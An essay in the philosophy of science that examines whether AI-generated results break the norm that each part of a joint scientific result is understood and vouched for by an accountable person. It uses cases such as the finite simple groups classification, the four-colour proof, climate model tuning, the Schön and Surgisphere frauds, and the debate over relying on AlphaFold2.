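# Whether AI contributors break the rule that every part of a scientific result is understood by someone accountable

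## What does the rule say, and where does it come from?

Groups do much of modern science, and in the largest groups no member can follow everything the others do. A result in particle physics may rest on the work of accelerator engineers, electronics specialists, programmers and statisticians, few of whom could do one another's jobs. Philosophers who study this division of labor mostly agree that it can still yield knowledge. AI systems now generate hypotheses, run analyses and write papers, and some people cite the division of labor as a precedent for accepting their results. If science already accepts results that no single person understands, it may seem inconsistent to reject one because an AI system reached it in a way nobody can follow.

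Some argue that physicists already publish collider results that no single physicist fully understands. Others reply that somebody understood each piece. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, treat the collider precedent as an objection to their own case for human-led science. They answer that depending on a human expert is acceptable because the work is still understood by a member of the community, whom others can question, contest and hold to account. When no human understands an AI system's output, the community has no such member.

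That answer is based on the rule that each part of a joint result has a person who understands it, vouches for it and is accountable for it, though no one needs to understand the whole. A part is any piece of the result that people can assign and judge separately, such as a lemma in a proof, the calibration of a detector, a program or a data analysis.

### Hardwig and the paper with 99 authors

The rule's philosophical source is the work of John Hardwig. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig began with things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct. He doubted that he could ever get the evidence for relativity, because he had struggled with freshman calculus. He held that such beliefs can still be rational. In his formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some claim *p*. B's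 reasons are about A, for instance that A has carried out the inquiry needed to establish *p*, and they add nothing to the case for *p* itself.

Epistemic dependence means holding a claim on the strength of someone else's evidence. The dependence is opaque when the person relying on that evidence could not assess it even with the other person's notebooks. Hardwig held that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with a person who has the evidence.

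His main example was a 1983 paper in *Physical Review Letters* with 99 authors. It reported on the production of charmed particles (short-lived particles containing a charm quark) at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig how the group had produced it. Building equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The experimenters split into five geographic groups, went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 charm events. A few people drafted the text, and the team met to argue over the analysis. Hardwig wrote that many people listed on such a paper would not know how a given number in it was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call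 for.

Hardwig reduced this kind of collaboration to five people. He used only letters, but bubble-chamber physics can fill them in:

- A knows how fine a track the camera can resolve.
- B knows how many photons the beam delivered.
- C takes the camera's resolution from A, and knows that with such a camera the short forked tracks are real charm decays.
- D takes the photon count from B and the decays from C, and knows how to turn the two into a production rate.
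- E reads the paper and takes the rate from D.

Hardwig saw two answers to whether anyone knows the production rate, and left the choice to the reader. Either D and E know it vicariously, without having all the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or the community of five knows it and no single member does. On both answers, every item in the chain has an owner, including the inferences. C and D each own a step that combines other people's findings, so somebody must also understand how the parts fit together.

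Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, made the scheme precise. For each premise, exactly one person holds the evidence first-hand, and exactly one person understands how the premises support the conclusion. Kappel then asked what the members know about each other. If each member knows that the others know their parts, nothing further is needed, because what is known must be true, so everyone can reason from it. In real collaborations, members often lack the evidence to know this about each other. Kappel argues that Hardwig had this harder case in mind, and it is where members rely on trust.

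In his second paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig argued that scientists who work together cannot avoid trusting one another, and that they must trust their colleagues' character as well as their skill. A trustworthy colleague, in his account, reports her beliefs truthfully and has formed them competently and conscientiously. He did not think self-interest could replace good character. Scientists who cheat risk exposure, but they are exposed too rarely, and institutions often punish fraud weakly or not at all.

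The epistemologists Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman object that a listener usually has plenty of indirect evidence, such as agreement among several informants, signs of sincerity and an expert's record of correct predictions, and so has little need for blind trust. Miller and Freiman report this objection in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*. Miller replies with two cases. In the first, a scientist accepts a report from a colleague whose data are good. In the second, he accepts an identical report from a colleague whose data are defective. The scientist has the same evidence about the colleague in both cases but gains knowledge only in the first, so the difference must lie with the colleague. This dispute is about how much indirect evidence the listener has, and it doesn't affect Hardwig's requirement that someone at the end of the chain has the evidence.

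### The rule in writing

Journal editors have written down much of the rule. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), recommends four criteria for authorship of a medical paper. An author must have contributed substantially to the design, the data or their interpretation; drafted the text or reviewed it critically; approved the final version; and agreed to be "accountable for all aspects of the work". Some journals enforce these criteria, including BMJ, whose *Authorship and contributorship* requires every author to meet all four.

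The rest of the criterion limits that last phrase to a duty to see that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved. Without that limit, every author would have to answer for everything. ICMJE divides the labour much as Hardwig's chain does. Authors are accountable for the parts they did themselves and should be able to say "which co-authors are responsible for specific other parts". They should also have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions. In large groups the standard is higher, and authors should have full confidence in both accuracy and integrity.

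The authorship criteria explicitly require authors to take responsibility for the work, but they do not state that the author responsible for a part must be able to explain why it holds. One can infer that requirement from the demand for a substantial contribution and from the expectation that the corresponding author will respond to critiques after publication. The same text excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work. These criteria are recommendations for medical journals, and they do not bind physics collaborations or mathematicians.

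### Three conditions that can fail separately

The rule combines three conditions, and an imagined detector calibration shows how one can be met without the others. The detector contains several hundred blocks of lead glass that flash when a particle enters. A physicist called Lena fires electrons of known energy into each block, records the flashes and draws up a table of factors for converting the size of a flash into an energy. Everyone else in the collaboration uses the table.

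**Someone understands the part.** A person understands a part if they can explain why it holds, defend it against questions and say when it would fail. Lena can explain why one block needs twice the correction of its neighbour, and she can warn that the table will become inaccurate as radiation darkens the glass. Suppose instead that she had inherited a program that prints the table, and that the energies came out right in every test she ran. She would have good reason to believe the table, and might even know that it is correct, but she would not understand why it is correct or be able to say what would make it wrong.

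Someone can know that a result holds without understanding why. People can pass on knowledge by word of mouth, but understanding, according to Heidari and Mohseni, requires inquirers to grasp the matter themselves. Hardwig had earlier given an extreme example, in which he could check a physicist's credentials and perhaps thereby know that a quark is a fundamental particle, with no idea what a quark is. Similarly, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. Heidari and Mohseni therefore separate verified findings, which have passed a field's accepted checks, from understood findings, which people can also explain, defend and contest.

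Colleagues can test for understanding, up to a point. Susann Wagenknecht, who observed an interdisciplinary research team, found that scientists asked their collaborators clarifying questions and judged them by their answers. Miller and Freiman count this among the ways researchers decide whom to trust. Lena would do well if questioned about her own table, but would soon run out of answers about the inherited program.

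**Someone vouches for the part.** To vouch for a part is to tell others that it is sound, so that they can build on it without checking it. Suppose a colleague finds Lena's unfinished table in a shared folder and copies the numbers into his analysis. Lena understands the table, but nobody has told the collaboration that it is ready for use. Someone can also vouch for a part without understanding it, as when a coordinator approves the table without looking at it.

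**That person is accountable.** An accountable person can be questioned about the part and bears consequences if it proves wrong. Lena could understand the table, sign it off and then leave physics without a forwarding address, so that there is no one to ask when the energies begin to drift two years later. A person can also be accountable for a part without understanding it. Ratti (2018) says in *Epistemic Trust* that senior co-authors who knew nothing of a fraud are still responsible, because they blindly trusted the person who committed it.

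Accountability also separates trust from reliance. Relying on something means expecting it to work, while trusting also means holding an agent responsible for it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, takes the usual test from the philosopher Annette Baier, which is that trust can be betrayed but reliance can only be disappointed. For example, the collaboration relies on the lead glass but trusts Lena. Koskinen finds that philosophers of scientific trust have often said little about instruments, and she reconstructs the view they seem to share, which is very nearly the rule applied to equipment. On this view, scientists may rely on an instrument whose workings are opaque to them as long as somebody understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted.

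Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trust from reliance differently than Baier does. For him, trusting a colleague means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to have them and is trying. A baseball manager relies in this sense on hitters who miss more often than they hit. Machery argues, against Hardwig, that science can work with reliance alone, provided scientists choose whom to rely on by genuine signs of competence and intention. His sense of reliance is more demanding than Baier's because it excludes a block of glass, which has no intentions and does not try.

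### The unstated assumption

To protect a result, the rule also needs the people who vouch for it to err more or less independently of one another. Neither Hardwig's chain nor the ICMJE criteria mention this condition. Hardwig came close to it when he remarked that bias in one's peers matters less than bias in an expert advising a layman, because peers will find it out, but peers who share the bias won't.

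Suppose a second physicist, Tomas, calibrates another detector that measures the same particles, and the collaboration compares his energies with Lena's. Suppose also that each calibration has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both calibrations are wrong in one case out of 400, and even then the results will probably disagree, which would reveal the problem. But if both physicists take the energy of their test electrons from the same mistaken logbook, both tables will be wrong in the same direction, and the comparison will miss the error because they agree. In general, if each errs with probability *e* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both err is *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*). With *e* at 5 per cent and *ρ* at one half, this is 2.6 per cent, about ten times the figure for independent errors.

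Even when errors are independent, a result with 100 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Correlation would lower that figure, because the errors would be concentrated in fewer results. But when errors are correlated, the collaboration loses the chance for one person's work to expose a fault in another's.

### Terms for checking

Some further terms belong to the checking of parts, by software or by people.

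| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language |
| Formal statement | The theorem as written in the proof assistant's language, which a human must compare with the intended claim |
| Correlated errors | Errors that occur together more often than independent errors would |
| Spot-checking | Examining a sample of parts and inferring the quality of the rest |
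| Sensitivity | The probability that a checker notices an error that is present in the part examined |

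## Did science done only by humans keep the rule?

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to start examining whether scientists have kept the rule, because a proof divides cleanly into lemmas and a reader should be able to check each one without relying on anyone else.

### A theorem announced before its proof was finished

The classification of the finite simple groups is among the largest joint proofs in mathematics. A group is, roughly, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A finite group is simple if it does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor. The theorem lists every such group. They fall into three broad types, plus 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

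Steingart (2012, *A Group Theory of Group Theory*) counts more than 100 mathematicians who worked on the classification of finite simple groups over more than 30 years. They wrote between 300 and 500 articles, filling 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages, and officially declared the work complete in 1981. Scientific American gives the length as 10,000 to 15,000 pages.

The mathematicians divided the problem among themselves. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Solomon describes the plan as a box with four compartments: small odd, large odd, small even and large even. Most finite simple groups consist of matrices. "Small" refers to the size of the matrices, and "even" means that their entries come from a number system with an even number of elements. Specialists call the small even groups quasithin.

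Geoffrey Mason announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups, but he never published the work. According to Aschbacher (1998), in *Quasithin Groups*, a few colleagues received a large manuscript slowly, in sections, so nobody realised until the 1990s that it was incomplete. Aschbacher wrote an ending that began where the manuscript stopped and assumed the results Mason said he had proved. He admitted that he had read the manuscript only superficially, and some lemmas seemed to be missing even from the part it covered. He believed Mason could have turned it into a proof with enough work, but Mason had moved to another subject and had no interest in finishing.

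Outsiders had noticed the problem too. Jean-Pierre Serre, who had just won the first Abel Prize, told Raussen and Skau (2004) in *I hope we shall continue* that he had argued for years with group theorists who called the classification a theorem. They told him that the quasithin case was not a gap, that it just hadn't been written up yet, and that there was an incomplete, unpublished manuscript of 800 pages. Serre thought this was a gap and could not see why they would not admit it.

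Aschbacher and Stephen Smith took on the whole case. Solomon had written that their proof would probably appear in 2001 or 2002. In his *Afterword to the Article "A Brief History of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups"* (2018), he recalls that the mathematician Serge Lang telephoned to scold him, because nobody can say that a theorem will be proved until it is. The proof came out in November 2004, in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. According to Ronan, in *The Classification*, it shows that no quasithin groups were missing from the list announced in 1981. The list was therefore right, but one of its four parts had no complete published proof for 23 years.

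For most of that time, all three conditions were in doubt for this one part. Mason came closest to understanding why the quasithin case held, but nobody fully did, because there was no complete argument. Many people still vouched for it. Mason had announced his result, Daniel Gorenstein had announced the whole classification after others misinformed him about the quasithin case, and specialists kept reassuring people like Serre. Colleagues knew to ask Mason about the proof, but accountability was weak because they had no way to make him finish it.

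The damage could also have spread beyond the quasithin part of the proof. The proof works by induction, so mathematicians identify a group by assuming that every smaller simple group inside it is already on the list. An unknown quasithin group inside a larger group could have invalidated arguments in the other parts, even though those arguments contained no mistakes of their own.

Other parts of the proof broke the rule in smaller ways. Aschbacher wrote in 2004, in an article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, that the original proof used "well-known" results whose proofs were scattered across the literature or missing from it. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* adds that some of these results turned out to be false. Over twenty years mathematicians found several gaps and closed most of them quickly. In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such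 proofs* (2005), Aschbacher wrote that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asked whether such an argument is a proof.

Even when a competent mathematician is responsible for a lemma, it may be wrong in a way that colleagues are unlikely to catch. Ronan quotes a mathematician who worried that someone working on the classification might have mistakenly ruled out a real group because he had no strong conviction that it existed. If the people checking his work also lacked that conviction, they would be likely to miss the group too.

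The repairs continue. In 1982 Gorenstein and Richard Lyons recruited Solomon to help write out the complete proof in one place, starting from a short list of background results. Gorenstein died in 1992, and the project had reached its tenth volume by 2023, with more to come. Another team, led by Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth, is taking a different approach to many of the same groups. If these projects and a related one of Aschbacher's succeed, Solomon expects two substantially different treatments of most of the proof. That would supply some of the independence the rule assumes. There would still be no second version of a long 1963 paper by Walter Feit and John Thompson, which shows that every simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements.

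In the meantime mathematicians used the theorem freely and, according to Aschbacher's 2004 article, settled virtually every major problem in finite group theory that was open before 1980. Serre saw no real harm in this, as long as people in other fields made clear which parts of their proofs depended on the classification. So for two decades mathematicians relied on a part that nobody had fully proved. But the specialists argued that a proof of this part existed and was merely unwritten. They never argued that the theorem could do without one, as one would expect of people who accepted the rule and thought, or hoped, that they were following it.

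### A proof with cases nobody surveyed

The four-colour theorem raises a different difficulty, because its proof was complete but no person had gone through all of it. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer.

Appel and Haken assumed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 1,500 arrangements of neighbouring regions and argued by hand that this map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each arrangement can be replaced with something smaller, and that a four-colouring of the resulting smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The original map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption. A computer took more than a thousand hours to check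 this second step for every arrangement.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a mathematician must be able to look over a whole proof, and that nobody could do this for the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, point out that his standard refers to a single reader, and that huge collaborations make it as hard to meet as computers do. They conclude that any good account of how mathematicians know the theorem classifying the finite simple groups has to be social. The rule is less demanding than Tymoczko's standard because it allows a community to divide the reading.

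Whether the four-colour proof kept the rule depends on what counts as a part. Nobody understood most of the arrangements one by one, so the proof broke the rule if each arrangement is a part. But if the program is the part, the people who wrote it could explain what it did, defend it and correct it. Treating the program as the part seems better, because every arrangement on the list is shown to be harmless in the same way. The program went through the possible colourings around the arrangement's edge and found a way to deal with each. A sceptic could pick an arrangement and test it with a different program. Heidari and Mohseni take a similar view, and say that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program.

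The part done by hand was less secure. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and colleagues (1996) wrote in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it because it was so complicated and tedious. They instead produced a new proof with a list of 633 arrangements. People understood the original proof and answered for it, but readers had checked less of it than its reputation suggested.

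Serre gave Raussen and Skau another reason for caution about computers. In the 1990s he received a computer-made list of about 20 subgroups of a certain group, and easily found about 30 by hand. The people who made it explained that they had run part of the computation in Japan and part in Germany, and had forgotten a piece in between. Even if each run had been perfect, the list would have been wrong, because nobody had made sure that the runs together covered the whole computation. But Serre also said that computer-aided proofs are often more convincing than standard ones full of diagrams and details "left to the reader".

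### Climate models and errors that cancel

In both mathematical cases people could say where one part ended and another began, but this is hard to do with climate models. A climate model is a program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and different specialists write the code for each. It seems an ideal case of Hardwig's division of labour, with an oceanographer to vouch for the ocean code and a cloud physicist for the cloud code.

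Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, Entrenchment, and the Future of Climate Model Pluralism*, argue that this picture is misleading. The components exchange information throughout a simulation, so each one's behaviour depends on the others. Modellers also adjust uncertain quantities until the whole model gives realistic results, and a change to one component may make up for a fault in another. These adjustments become hard to remove because later modellers build on them. They argue that nobody can reliably say which component is responsible when the model does well or badly.

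An example with invented numbers shows how a correct part can make the whole worse. Suppose that low clouds cover 40 per cent of a region and reflect 40 per cent of the sunlight that hits them. They then reflect 16 per cent of the region's sunlight. The model produces too little cloud, covering only 32 per cent of the region. Its developers know from satellites how much sunlight the region should reflect, so they make the clouds brighter until the total comes out right:

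| | Cloud cover | Share of light the clouds reflect | Share of the region's sunlight reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clouds | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| Tuned model | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| Model after somebody corrects the cover | 40% | 50% | 20% |

A cloud physicist now writes better code that gets the cloud cover exactly right. The model then reflects 20 per cent of the sunlight instead of 16. If the region receives 340 watts per square metre, it loses an extra 13.6 watts per square metre, more than three times the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and the simulated climate becomes far too cold. Although the new code is the only part of the model that is right, anyone who judged it by the model's output would reject it.

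The cancellation may also fail when the climate changes. Suppose warming reduces cloud cover by five percentage points, both in reality and in the tuned model. The real region reflects 2 per cent less of its sunlight, but the modelled region reflects 2.5 per cent less because its clouds are too bright. Although the model matches today's climate perfectly, it exaggerates the effect of losing cloud by a quarter.

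Real climate models have had errors of this sort. In *The "Too Few, Too Bright" Tropical Low-Cloud Problem*, Nam, Bony and colleagues (2012) found that a generation of models simulated too little low cloud over the tropics and made it too reflective.

The cloud physicist meets part of the rule, because she can explain the physics in her code and answer questions about it. But she can vouch for the code only in combination with the components it was tuned to work with, and if the model goes wrong, her colleagues may not be able to tell whether the fault is hers. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, whom Habgood-Coote and Tanswell discuss, holds that a counterexample to a theorem should lead mathematicians to the particular step in the proof that failed. A new quasithin group found in 1990 would have led them straight to Mason's manuscript, whereas a bad forecast from a tuned climate model may not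 be traceable to a particular component.

This problem is a matter of degree. Modellers do test components separately, for example by running the atmosphere with observed sea temperatures or by comparing cloud code with detailed simulations of a small area. The basic case for greenhouse warming also rests on physics that does not depend on tuned clouds. To make the adjustments easier to question, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, urged modelling groups to document how they tune. A critic could then find out whom to ask about an adjustment, although documentation would not separate the components again.

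### Judgements that nobody adds up

Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla (2014), in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research*, find a similar problem in human projects that spread the work over many specialists and places, so that no one has the expertise to oversee it all.

Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla conclude that huge collaborations face a crisis of accountability. Their argument is that researchers constantly have to choose between risks of error. A stricter test for side effects, for example, produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Which is better depends partly on how bad each mistake would be, so the choice involves values as well as evidence. In a small laboratory, one person can make such choices consistently and explain them afterwards. In a huge collaboration, many people with different interests make them locally, and often nobody writes them down.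 The result then reflects a mixture of values that no one chose or can describe.

In a hypothetical drug trial across 50 hospitals, nurses decide which complaints are serious enough to record, doctors decide which of those the drug might have caused, and a statistician decides which reports are complete enough to count. Each wants to avoid false alarms, and as a result wrongly excludes 10 per cent of the real side effects that reach them. Each could defend that loss, but only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, of the real side effects are counted. The published figure is too low by more than a quarter, and perhaps nobody in the trial would have accepted that if asked.

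The nurses, the doctors and the statistician in the imagined trial each understand their own part, but nobody is responsible for the step that combines their findings. In Hardwig's chain, somebody was responsible for each such step. The argument is therefore better read as an account of how collaborations break the rule without noticing than as proof that they must. The organisers could ensure that someone can answer for the combination by setting common definitions before the trial, having one committee classify every complaint, and asking the statistician to report how the result changes under stricter and looser criteria. This is harder if the decisions are so numerous or routine that the people who make them don't see them as decisions.

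In 2011 OPERA, a collaboration of well over a hundred physicists in Italy, reported that neutrinos (very light particles that rarely interact with matter) had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Within months the group traced the result mainly to a badly connected optical fibre, and its two leading members resigned in 2012. The case doesn't refute the argument, even though the group found the fault and people bore consequences, because a fibre is either properly connected or it isn't, while the strictness of a test for side effects has no single correct setting. OPERA shows that a large group can answer for a mistake in its equipment, but not that anyone could answer for a hundred reasonable choices that add up to a bad one.

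Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla want collaborators to address this by modeling the collaboration itself, including the participants' interests and values and how these affect the methods and the result.

### Co-authors who could not see the data

In the remaining cases, people put their names to parts they had not examined. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, reported a series of spectacular results, including transistors made from single molecules. In 2002 other physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had the same random noise. Bell Labs asked a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to investigate, and that September the committee found misconduct by Schön in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Journals later retracted many of his papers.

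According to the Beasley report, Schön made the devices, took the measurements and processed the data almost entirely alone. None of his co-authors witnessed the most important results. He kept no proper laboratory notebooks and deleted most of his original data. The work appeared to follow the rule because Schön could talk about the measurements convincingly and his co-authors vouched for them by signing the papers. But only Schön could have known whether the measurements were real, and he was lying about them.

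The committee cleared all the co-authors of misconduct. It did not accept that every author is responsible for the whole of a joint paper, but it asked whether Bertram Batlogg, the senior co-author, had been critical enough of such extraordinary claims. It also noted that physicists had no clear, agreed standard for co-authors' responsibilities to one another. The committee's judgment was milder than Ratti's view that blind trust makes senior co-authors responsible for a fraud. Within weeks, the American Physical Society responded to this breach of the rule by adding co-authors' responsibilities to its ethics guidelines, which put part of the rule in writing.

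Eighteen years later the same weakness appeared in medicine, where journals already had written rules. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were trying against Covid-19. It claimed to cover 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and linked the drug to a higher risk of death. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug a few days later. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the four authors.

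Outside researchers soon found problems with the study. For example, it reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. The other three authors asked for an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data, citing agreements with its clients. On 4 June, less than two weeks after publication, the three retracted the paper and wrote that they could no longer vouch for the sources of the data. Another paper based on Surgisphere data, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted the same day. Its authors said that not all of them had had access to the raw data.

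The co-authors understood the statistics and the medicine, but from the beginning they had no way to check whether the patients' records were genuine. They vouched for the records anyway, and they were accountable in the sense that they had to answer publicly and their paper was retracted. Later that year, *The Lancet* began to require that more than one author have directly accessed and verified the data. A second person with access to the data might have helped in Schön's case too, but only if that person had examined it.

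### Practice or norm?

Scientists did not always keep the rule. Heidari and Mohseni reply to the argument that such lapses excuse AI, which is the fifth objection they consider. According to this objection, scientists have always given up some understanding as they went along. Most physicists could not work out for themselves the theory behind their own instruments, and most people who use statistical software could not do its calculations by hand. If science has coped with that, AI may seem to be more of the same.

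Heidari and Mohseni answer that understanding is a matter of degree, and that we should ask whether a practice increases or reduces a community's understanding. When individuals gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whom others could still question. AI can take over a task without that understanding passing to anyone. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the checking too. Discussing the four-colour theorem, they add that AI-generated proofs may have no strategy that a human understands.

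This reply's weak point is its claim that understanding usually passed to somebody. The four-colour theorem supports the claim, and so does a statistical package that its programmers can explain. The quasithin case fits less well, because much of what Mason understood stayed in a manuscript that hardly anyone read closely, and Aschbacher and Smith had to write 1,200 pages to make up for the loss. The reply also doesn't show that AI work must stay beyond human understanding. People can study an AI-made proof after it appears, and may come to understand it better than anyone understood the quasithin groups in 1990. The reply does establish that calling something a loss of understanding leaves open whether another person has gained that understanding.

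Scientists' reactions to breaches suggest that they held the rule as a norm. Group theorists denied that they had a gap, and then two of them spent years closing it. Journals retracted the Schön and Surgisphere papers, and a professional society and a leading medical journal tightened their requirements. This evidence is biased, because breaches become famous when somebody objects to them, and routine breaches that nobody minded would not have led to retractions. The cases therefore show that many scientists treated the rule as binding once a failure came to light, but not how often science kept it.

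Climate modelling is the main exception, because modellers know about the problem, have only partly fixed it and reasonably keep using the models. This makes climate models a better precedent for AI than particle colliders. Even so, people wrote the models' components, can explain the physics in them, and can swap one component for another to see what changes. Climate models are therefore a precedent for using parts that nobody can judge in isolation, but not for using parts that nobody understands.

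## Must someone understand a part before others may rely on it?

Biologists already build on parts whose derivation nobody can follow. Most come from AlphaFold2, a program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published in 2021. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold up. A protein's shape largely determines what it does and which drugs can attach to it. By 2020 experimenters had worked out about 170,000 of these shapes, often by firing X-rays at crystals, which is slow and expensive. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on those shapes to predict others, and its database now holds more than 200 million predictions.

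Zakharova writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that most scientists take a structure from the database without first testing it. In drug research, they design molecules to fit the predicted structure, and laboratory tests come much later. DeepMind's engineers can describe how they designed and trained the program, but nobody can explain how the numbers it learned in training turn a particular sequence of amino acids into a particular shape.

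Suppose a chemist named Amina wants to block an enzyme in the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. No one has determined the enzyme's shape by experiment, so she downloads the predicted structure, finds a pocket on its surface and has 40 molecules made to fit it. She will need a year to find out whether any of them binds. Philosophers disagree about whether she may rely on the structure until then as she would on a colleague's result.

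### Nobody to trust

Koskinen argues that the best account philosophers have of trust in science cannot explain why Amina may do this. The argument has five steps:

1. Scientists who work together need to trust one another, and mere reliance is not enough. They cannot check everything a colleague does, and a colleague can cheat, be careless or settle a judgement call in a way they would reject.
2. They can trust only someone who is able to take responsibility for what they do.
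3. Some AI systems are opaque to everyone, including their makers. Koskinen takes the definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is essentially opaque to people if human limits make it impossible for them to know everything about it that bears on whether its results are justified.
4. Such a system cannot take responsibility for its results, and no person can take full, informed responsibility for workings that nobody can grasp.
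5. Scientists who use the system therefore depend on something they cannot trust, with no one behind it whom they could trust instead. The accepted account of scientific trust does not cover them.

Ordinary instruments do not cause this problem, because scientists can trust the engineers who understand them. Koskinen thinks the accepted account worked only by coincidence. Until recently, whenever scientists depended on something they could not assess, a responsible person could assess it.

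One could try to avoid the conclusion by rejecting the argument's first step and settling for reliance instead of trust. Koskinen, however, thinks the arguments for trust are too strong for any promising account to ignore completely.

Koskinen does not conclude that scientists should stop using AI. She agrees with Duede (2022) that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests ideas and people justify them by other means. Amina's choice of molecules mostly fits this description, because the laboratory test will show whether they bind. But suppose one of them works, and she publishes a paper claiming that this is because it fills the pocket. If her only evidence for the pocket is the prediction, Koskinen's problem applies to that claim.

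### Can developers answer for a system they cannot follow?

The philosopher Uwe Peters accepts that science needs trust but argues that people can take responsibility for an opaque system. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) says that taking responsibility for a tool could mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on the first meaning, which Peters considers far too strict.

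He gives two examples. Parents do not fully understand why their three-year-old acts as he does, but they are responsible if the child damages something. Researchers do not fully understand their own minds, as Koskinen herself says. If people could be responsible only for processes they fully understood, no scientist could be responsible for her own conclusions.

The example of the child is weak because it concerns liability for damage, and Amina needs somebody to vouch for a claim. Parents who pay for a broken window do not vouch for their son's account of how it broke. The comparison with researchers is harder to dismiss.

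Koskinen answered it later in 2024, and Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, quotes her answer at length before replying. She wrote that scientists can make public everything their colleagues need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, so it does not matter that their thoughts are partly hidden. For example, a researcher who sorts data into classes must be able to explain on request why they put a particular item in a particular class. In her view, software that tries to explain an AI system's outputs cannot provide such an explanation. She agreed that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making opaque tools, but she denied that they can take informed responsibility for what the tools conclude.

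Peters replied with the case of a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan. She points to plaques in one region of the brain, describes her training and cites her record of accurate diagnoses. If these are good public reasons, he argued, an AI system with explanation software can in principle supply similar ones. Programs such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of the input contributed to an output. Developers can test those estimates by hiding the features rated most important to see whether the system's performance drops, or by checking whether several explanation programs agree.

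He added that all conclusions from evidence carry some uncertainty, so uncertainty about an AI system's reasons cannot by itself rule out trust. He holds that trust and responsibility come in degrees. He also rejected Koskinen's claim that he considers reliability enough. He said developers must also have experts validate the system, involve scientists in its design, keep monitoring it, and provide explanations that are faithful enough to how it works.

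Explanation software gives public reasons only where people know independently why the highlighted feature matters. The radiologist's reasons work because doctors already know that plaques accompany Alzheimer's. How much the software could help Amina depends on what it finds. AlphaFold2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species, and biologists know that when two positions in a protein tend to mutate together, the amino acids there are often in contact. If the software showed that such a pattern had led AlphaFold2 to place two stretches of the enzyme side by side, a biologist could judge whether that was a good reason. But if it showed only that thousands of small influences had together fixed the position of one loop, nobody could judge them.

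Peters is right that uncertainty alone cannot disqualify a result. But Amina needs to know where the structure is doubtful as well as how doubtful it is overall. A crystallographer who had solved it could tell her that one loop came out blurred, probably because it moves. The rule requires this kind of understanding, which falls between Peters's two meanings of responsibility. Someone must be able to explain why the part holds and when it would fail, but no one has to follow every step inside a program or a mind.

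### How AlphaFold2 earned its reputation

Jakob Ortmann thinks AlphaFold2 is a counterexample to Koskinen's view. In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that scientists may rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand its workings, provided that tests have convincingly established its reliability in the relevant context. Scientists do need to trust the researchers who ran the tests, so people are still accountable, but for the tests rather than for individual predictions. The philosopher Baron goes further, claiming that a good record can justify trust in the system itself, and Robertson (2025) defends this claim against an opponent in *AI, Trust and Reliability*.

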